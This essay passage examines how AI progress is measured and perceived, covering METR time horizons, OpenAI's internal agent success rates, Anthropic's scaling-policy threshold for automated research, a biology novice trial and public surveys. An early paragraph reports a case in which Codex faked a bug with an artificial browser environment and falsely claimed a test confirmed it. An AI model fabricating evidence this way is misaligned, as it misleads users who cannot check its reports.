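Sceptics can argue that everyday use shows a model's judgment more accurately than a famous proof does, because the public sees only the work that passed a checker. In the first Fermat run, an agent approved a false lemma, but Lean would never have accepted a proof of it. When a program rejects every mistake, a model can succeed just by trying often enough. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer has no such program, and gets whatever the model writes. Developers also choose which long runs to announce, and outsiders rarely learn how many others failed.

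In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes what can happen without a checker. In 2025, he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video as proof. The video was convincing, but when he tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the bug. A less suspicious user would have accepted the wrong answer and thought highly of the product.

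The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu thought the agent had saved him a lot of time despite the fabrication, so he started using agents more. He could do this safely because he knew how to check the answer.

### Longer tasks and harder judgments

Models could still be improving at work a computer can't check, only more slowly. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by adding tasks that would take people far longer than METR's earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks. They estimated that the best models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would make the horizons ten times as long in a year.

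The growth rate of time horizons seems more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong contributor, reanalysed METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by 10% or more. But if METR's figures for human times were all too high or all too low, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

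The open-ended tasks tested judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

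The same summary also includes evidence of progress. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar marks competent work, because METR already employs people who design evaluations well and may have no use for a merely competent design.

Verbal ratings can't be turned into a doubling time, so these results don't show whether judgment is improving half as fast as programming or a tenth as fast. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

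METR (2026) had noticed similar weaknesses in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

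The recent acceleration in AI progress may also be limited to certain kinds of task. Epoch AI found it on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up in the same way on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models had no external tools. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that kind of test. But it had only about a year of early data for WeirdML V2, so it could have missed a change.

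Better models do help people with research when the result can be measured. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly given either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of their own working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot with a single task, which researchers could score by timing the script. A similar experiment on choosing a research question would be much more informative but much harder to score.

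### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

The best public data on real work come from OpenAI, which in November published estimates of how often coding agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the rates for tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
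|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. The gains therefore extend beyond benchmarks, at least for people who work with AI all day. But agents still failed or needed help with more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed 75% of the inference and serving tasks, which is probably too harsh. If the 25% counts only tasks that agents finished alone, the other 75% includes tasks they finished after a person answered a question or corrected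 one mistake.

Small budgets probably don't explain the failures. Udinmwen reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 of agent computation a day, thousands of times the $3 that security testers commonly allow per challenge. If agents still can't finish a four-hour job for these users, the reason is probably the model, the harness or the job.

The figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and those choices change. Suppose serving code and monitoring were the only two kinds of work, and agents' success rates on them never changed. If all the delegated tasks were serving code, the overall success rate would be 25%. If researchers then delegated monitoring too, until it made up 39% of tasks, the overall rate would rise to 46%, which would look like a great improvement in AI even though no agent had got better at either kind of work.

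The table may also understate the improvement since March, because people usually give better tools harder work. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If hard tasks then rise from 20% to 80% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate falls from 50% to 40%. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Grouping tasks by length reduces this bias, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, and the lengths are estimates.

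Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would separate the two effects. METR's benchmark reuses its tasks in this way, but they are tasks that suit a benchmark. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

The October rates are consistent with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI used the term for an AI that people direct and assign clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take an experienced researcher days. An agent that finishes about a third of 4-to-8-hour tasks alone can meet that definition, because it allows for human direction and sets no success rate. Gear Live (2026) quotes OpenAI as cautioning that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful".

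### Are real-work horizons tens of times shorter?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the most influential forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own companies with horizons projected from benchmarks. He makes the projections by converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score, into a METR-style horizon.

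When Naam matches the models, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If he instead uses the 26.7-hour projection for the best model on 1 September, the ratios rise to 133 and 177, which implies that the companies' own 80% horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

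A 12-minute horizon seems impossible if agents finish 46% of tasks that take 2 to 4 hours. But the two figures fit together, because success on real work falls off slowly as tasks get longer. Fitting METR's time-horizon formula to OpenAI's two groups, with typical lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, gives these rough estimates:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
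|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two data points are too few to test the formula, and the 80% estimates lie well outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to the figure Naam uses, and the table suggests how people can look at the same agents and disagree about progress. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. People who want an agent to attempt hard jobs and don't mind checking the results have therefore seen rapid progress, while those who want to hand over a job without checking the results have seen very little.

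Naam lists three replies to his argument. The first is that ECI may be the wrong measure. This has some force, because 26.7 hours at 80% success is far beyond what METR can measure reliably, so the conversion assumes that a pattern among weaker models continues. METR's own trend gives a lower figure. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February, and if horizons doubled every 3.6 months from there, they would have reached roughly 4 hours by September. This is a crude projection from one model, and newer models may have beaten it, but it would reduce the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 20. Real horizons are much shorter on either estimate, but the claim that they are more than a hundred times shorter depends heavily on the index.

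Uncertainty about how long people take can't close the rest of the gap by itself, because even an error as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered would only reduce a ratio of 20 to about 9.

Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam has data for. That could matter when he compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company. It matters much less for the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's real results with a projection for OpenAI's own models. To close a 33-fold gap, Anthropic would need a lead of five doublings, which is about 18 months at METR's pace. The companies' released models have been much closer than that. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing comparable data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,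 so outsiders can't check for now.

The most interesting reply is the last one, that real work includes jobs no agent could finish alone. A researcher may ask for the cause of a bug that doesn't exist, or for a change that needs someone else's permission. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. In real work, these tasks limit the success rate an agent can reach, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to that limit. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same calculation would give an October 80% horizon of 34 minutes on the remaining tasks, or 78 minutes if 30% were impossible.

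Combined with METR's slower trend, a 30% share of impossible tasks would shrink the gap to a factor of about three. That share may be much too high, and without that assumption the gap is still large. How much the reply proves also depends on what the horizon is used for. Impossible tasks should be left out when measuring a model's ability, but a forecast of how soon AI could do research without people should count them, because a company with no people would still have to deal with them.

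Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long agents can work reliably on ordinary research tasks. His largest ratios are weaker evidence. A gap at one moment also doesn't show that horizons on real work will keep growing slowly, and agents' success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

### More code, somewhat more software

Finished tasks are only useful if they lead to something people want, and much faster coding may lead to only a little more software. Suppose that writing code is 40% of the work in a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and agreeing on changes. If AI made the coding three times as fast and changed nothing else, releases would rise by only 36%, however good the code was. Even instant coding would raise them by only 67%.

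Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that they still need programmers and ship software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. Generalising from programming, he expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects people to do the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential.

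His argument explains why success on individual tasks can rise quickly while a company's output rises slowly. It is weaker as a forecast, because agents may also learn to do some of the work between tasks. In the second Fermat run, for example, a lead agent divided the work among 999 others without a researcher directing it. But that run had a fixed goal, and the work people do between tasks often includes choosing the goal.

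Faster work by individuals may not speed up science either. Narayanan notes that researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He thinks AI makes the slowdown worse because people who use the same models end up with similar ideas, though he suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research. OpenAI expects its overall progress to rise more slowly than the amount of code it writes and the number of experiments it runs.

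In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that AI is a normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly building better AI systems) breaks the pattern. Even then, he says, no single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Moving the boundary

The range of work a computer can check is not fixed. Luu used to work for Centaur, a chip designer where engineers wrote hardly any tests by hand and did not review one another's code by default. About 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran random tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. He now uses similar methods with coding agents, and says programmers who tried them immediately found bugs, including some they had missed when they just asked an agent to look.

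A company that builds such tests gives its agents a check closer to the one Lean gave the Fermat agents, so it can benefit from long runs that would be risky without one. Two companies with the same subscription may therefore get very different results, and both could be right about what AI does for them. This would fit the accounts Mollick collected from executives, in which a few small teams had become far more productive than the rest of their companies.

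Tests can't check every kind of work. A random test can show that a program crashes, but not that customers need it. The gains carry over best to programming and technical research with a clear target, where agents can try again and a person can recognise success. They carry over least to decisions about what to aim for, such as which measure matters or which evaluation is worth building. Models have improved at these decisions, but METR's researchers still couldn't use the results.

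There is much less evidence for the rest of the economy, because OpenAI's figures cover AI researchers and Narayanan's main example is software. An accountant, nurse or civil servant who finds agents little help could be missing a gain, or could be right about their job. No comparable measurements of their work exist to show which is true.

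## How does the gap affect developers' judgments about dangerous capabilities?

Developers run the longest jobs and the largest teams of agents, so they seldom miss a gain for lack of a hard enough task. They can still misjudge a danger, because many tests are now too easy for their best models, and the evidence developers use instead, much of it staff opinion and internal records, is hard to interpret. In the case with the most public evidence, Anthropic could see by August 2026 that its progress was close to a limit it had set for itself. The dispute since then has been over how to measure that progress and what to tell the public about it.

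### How a developer decides

Developers first set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for helping well-funded teams develop new kinds. Another covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the last covers automated research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff argue from the evidence they collect rather than from a single test, and the company makes the final decision.

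A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists several kinds of evidence. Automated tests covered AI research tasks, such as speeding up code and training a language model. In biology, experts also tried to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic ran an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. It also surveyed its staff about how they used the model. By August 2026, internal records mattered too. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Claude was then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production software.

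The result of an automated test can depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on AI chips. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online page of notes on the model, Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster in the standard harness, while the later Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. But in an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster, so changing the harness helped as much as switching to the newer model.

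That result was also a false alarm. The standard harness had hidden an ability, but the ability was less significant than the test's designers had expected. Anthropic associates a 300-fold speed-up on this task with about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 easily passed that mark but was nowhere near able to take over a researcher's job. The task suits AI unusually well because a kernel can be scored by timing it.

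Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card also reports that a team of agents scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, while the best single agent scored 83.73%. When a developer states the harness like this, readers can judge how much a score depends on it. Many published results don't even state the token limit.

Time limits also affect these judgments. *METR*, another page of the same notes, describes METR's pre-release test of Mythos Preview. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and apply those insights. But the model judged ideas poorly and was overconfident in its conclusions. A shortage of time added to these weaknesses, so the test can't show how good a researcher the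 model would be over a month.

### What a chat can reveal about biological weapons

Short tests are a poor guide to automated research, where a model has to keep a project going for days, and to hacking, where AISI's results changed greatly with larger token budgets. Ordinary conversations give developers a better guide to the danger in biology, because a person could do the physical work and ask a chatbot for help at each step.

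*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people much like those described in Anthropic's lower weapons threshold. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no experience of laboratory biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a real laboratory, four hours a day, on harmless tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

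| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but four of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. During the trial, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it overestimated it and grew more confident that it would have helped them.

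AI did seem to help a little. On the cell-growing task, 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

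So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The participants may also have used the models badly. They had just four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

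The trial's models are well over a year old. They often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a novice couldn't tell. An agent with the right software could catch some of these errors, so this part of the work may depend on tools and longer runs. But the researchers supplied the materials and simplified some tasks, which made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

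The trial of students using a chat window provides even less evidence about Anthropic's higher threshold. That threshold concerns a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, using a model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists who could otherwise guide the work. The trial can't show whether a model could fill that role.

### Sixteen employees

Anthropic's tests for automated research stopped being useful around the time of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model did so well on most of them that the results could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was now relying on "vibes". METR had a similar problem, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its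 expanded set of time-horizon tasks as nearly saturated.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a less sceptical answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

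METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey. If all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, the survey would have recorded 16 reassuring answers. Staff could read in its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule the danger in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant error in the original report and expected Anthropic to correct it.

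METR also doubts that employees can estimate a model's maximum capabilities when they haven't used it for long. Like a casual user, an expert researcher who has had a new model for a week has probably not yet found the harness that doubles its score.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a field of research. Developers don't have evidence from public use when they decide whether to release a model, and they never get it for a model that stays inside the company.

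### Can people tell how much AI speeds them up?

METR had a particular reason to distrust the survey, because programmers in one of its own trials had misjudged how AI affected their speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. It increased that time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

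The result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither difference is statistically significant, and both probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. As agents become more useful, it gets harder to run experiments that test whether people judge them accurately.

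Surveys are easier to run, but the answers depend on the question. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt they worked three times as fast with AI but thought their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed participants down. The trial involved different people and measured time, not value, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the survey estimates look high.

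Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026, their median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four. A month later, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Both statements could be true, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa (2026) cites one rough formula for this:

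*progress* = *labour*^0.55 × *compute*^0.45

If AI had the same effect as everyone working four times as fast, with computing power unchanged, progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Either the formula is wrong or the staff meant something weaker than a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* favours the second explanation. With a true fourfold gain, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour.

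Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic had announced that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI didn't speed up the rest of their work, their total output under a standard economic model would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as high. The result stays close to 2.8 under a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may ask it for things they barely need. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

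In the formula above, a value of 2.5 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's progress has therefore more than doubled in speed according to the staff survey, but not according to the count of code.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

A doubling in the rate of progress matters because it could cross the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's policy. The company will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. Dramatic acceleration means Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, is substantially responsible.

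Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. The policy gives the example of a company that used to triple both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms every year, a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the combined gain would be 81-fold in a year.

The risk report that Anthropic published in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but "not yet" a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The published report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as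 "roughly two" instead of "not yet" a doubling.

The company had therefore noticed the acceleration, and its staff, unlike readers of the public version, knew how close the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, in which case Anthropic missed the crossing.

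METR published a separate, closer assessment of Anthropic's progress on the same day in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025.

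| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR thinks the true figure is around two but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The index also mainly covers well-specified tasks, where AI improves fastest.

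METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and 1.9 times with it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to keep useful information from competitors. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

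That same week, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company files an S-1 before selling shares to the public, and has legal reasons to warn investors in it about what might happen. Anthropic's position rests on data that few outsiders have seen and on the wording of its policy, under which the threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic determines that it has been.

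Ajeya Cotra read the same policy and concluded that the threshold had already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she relies on METR's public conclusions that progress has roughly doubled and that AI is probably the main reason. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts, so she is trusting her colleagues' judgment about the cause.

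The policy's wording supports Cotra on the cause, since it requires only that automation be a plausible explanation, and METR thinks it is the likely one. The speed is less clear, because the central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two and the comparison period may be the wrong one. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without much AI help, but METR used an average over 19 months. If the fastest stretch was 10% faster than that average, the ratio would be 1.7. But if AI was already helping in 2025, progress without it would have been slower, and the ratio would be higher than 1.9.

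The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. If the company believes AI will soon make its progress twice as fast, it has arguably met the condition already. Anthropic's wording, "may imminently meet", therefore differs very little from "has met", mainly because "may" expresses a possibility rather than an expectation.

Cotra also works out how much faster researchers would have to be. In the policy's example, if computing power still only triples each year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach an 81-fold total gain. That much algorithmic progress used to take three years. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

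She notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now claim a gain of about 12 times. The match is weaker support than it looks, because her figure follows from METR's estimate and several rough assumptions, and the staff figure is the kind of self-report that proved unreliable in METR's trials. Kwa's July estimate was about 2.5 times, although it counted only the effect of coding agents and used older data.

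Part of the acceleration might also be a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a line 1.6 times as steep as the old one. The new line fits the data quite well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview might owe its lead to a larger model trained with more compute, or to tuning for Anthropic's own benchmarks. If so, progress could slow again, whereas the policy concerns a self-reinforcing trend. METR argues that a jump alone can't explain the data, and dprkay agrees. dprkay guesses that progress reached double the old rate only recently, after running at about 1.5 times that rate for much of 2026.

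People who follow AI closely had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't predicted a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a one-off step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The models that Anthropic hadn't made public made that argument much harder, but even an expert who ran agents all day couldn't have seen that evidence.

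### What a wrong call costs

How much a missed crossing matters depends on what the developer would have done differently. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, regular checks of its models' behaviour, and reports that outside experts review. In April, it said it had already launched the security projects. In August, it was also holding back "Model 2", a model that appeared stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It did so without declaring that it had crossed the threshold and without slowing its development overall.

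Recognising a threshold crossing in July might therefore have changed little inside Anthropic. It would have mattered more to governments and competitors, who would have had several more months' notice. The policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry at this point, including protecting models against the best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

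False alarms also do harm. Safeguards against misuse already send some legitimate biology and security questions to weaker models, and if a developer declares a danger too early, fewer people may believe its next warning. If policymakers had acted on the forecasts for the novice trial, they would have planned for a large effect that didn't appear in the trial. This is a reason to test such forecasts in a laboratory where possible, but it doesn't make precautions against biological weapons a mistake, because one success could be catastrophic and models have improved since the trial.

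A threshold can also come too late even when everyone measures it correctly. Kwa points out that a rule about AI's contribution leaves out the effect of extra computing power. If Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made its researchers 3.5 times as productive, then by his formula AI alone would barely double the pace of research, but the two together would make it about five times as fast. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

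## How does the gap affect what the public and policymakers believe?

Most people expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, as you would expect if they don't see the largest gains. But few Americans are relaxed about AI. Most want more regulation, and people who use AI every day worry about it almost as much as everyone else. It is much less clear that personal experience of AI has affected government policy. In August 2025, two White House advisers said that fears of imminent superhuman AI had proved wrong. Ten months later, the same administration effectively banned a new model three days after its release, although most people had never seen what it could do.

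### What people think AI can do

In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. More people rated AI above humans than below them for factual knowledge (44% against 18%) and, narrowly, for complex reasoning (33% against 28%). More rated it below humans than above them for creativity (37% against 25%). People who said they used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on all three than people who rarely or never used it.

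That could mean that using AI shows people what it can do, or that people who already think highly of AI use it more. The question is also vague. There is no agreed measure of how well an AI "thinks", so nobody can use these answers to calculate the size of the perception gap. Some people seem to have been expressing their politics rather than judging AI. On balance, Americans rated AI above the average person by 4 points, but above Democrats by 13 points and above Republicans by 15.

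Frequent use doesn't seem to teach people much about AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and adults in general got 48%, roughly what they would have scored by guessing on every statement. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Knowing facts about AI isn't the same as knowing what a frontier agent can do, but the result is a reason not to assume that heavy users are well informed.

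Both surveys group people by how often they use AI, not by what they ask it to do, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening counts as a heavier user than someone who gives an agent one 12-hour job a month. *The AI perception gap*, a 2026 blog post by a software developer, describes an experienced engineer who uses AI tools daily, has tried several models, and thinks they have hardly improved in a year. The blogger agrees that the engineer's experience is genuine, but thinks the most productive programmers hand whole jobs to agents instead of asking for code and pasting it in. If this difference in how people use AI is what matters, polls that measure only frequency will not show it.

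Still, most people haven't concluded from their own chats that AI has stalled. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and only 8% more slowly. These answers don't show how capable people think AI is, because someone who expected almost no progress could be surprised by a little. But if many people had concluded from a chatbot's silly answers that progress was over, far more than 8% should have said AI was developing more slowly than they expected.

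### Whose forecasts were too low?

People who say AI has moved faster than they expected are probably remembering correctly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

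| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

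Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd wrote in October that the solution still lacked formal validation, which could take several years. But a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, about 28 years ahead of the median estimate. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called a similar prediction "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, a former head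 of Google, made it in July 2025.

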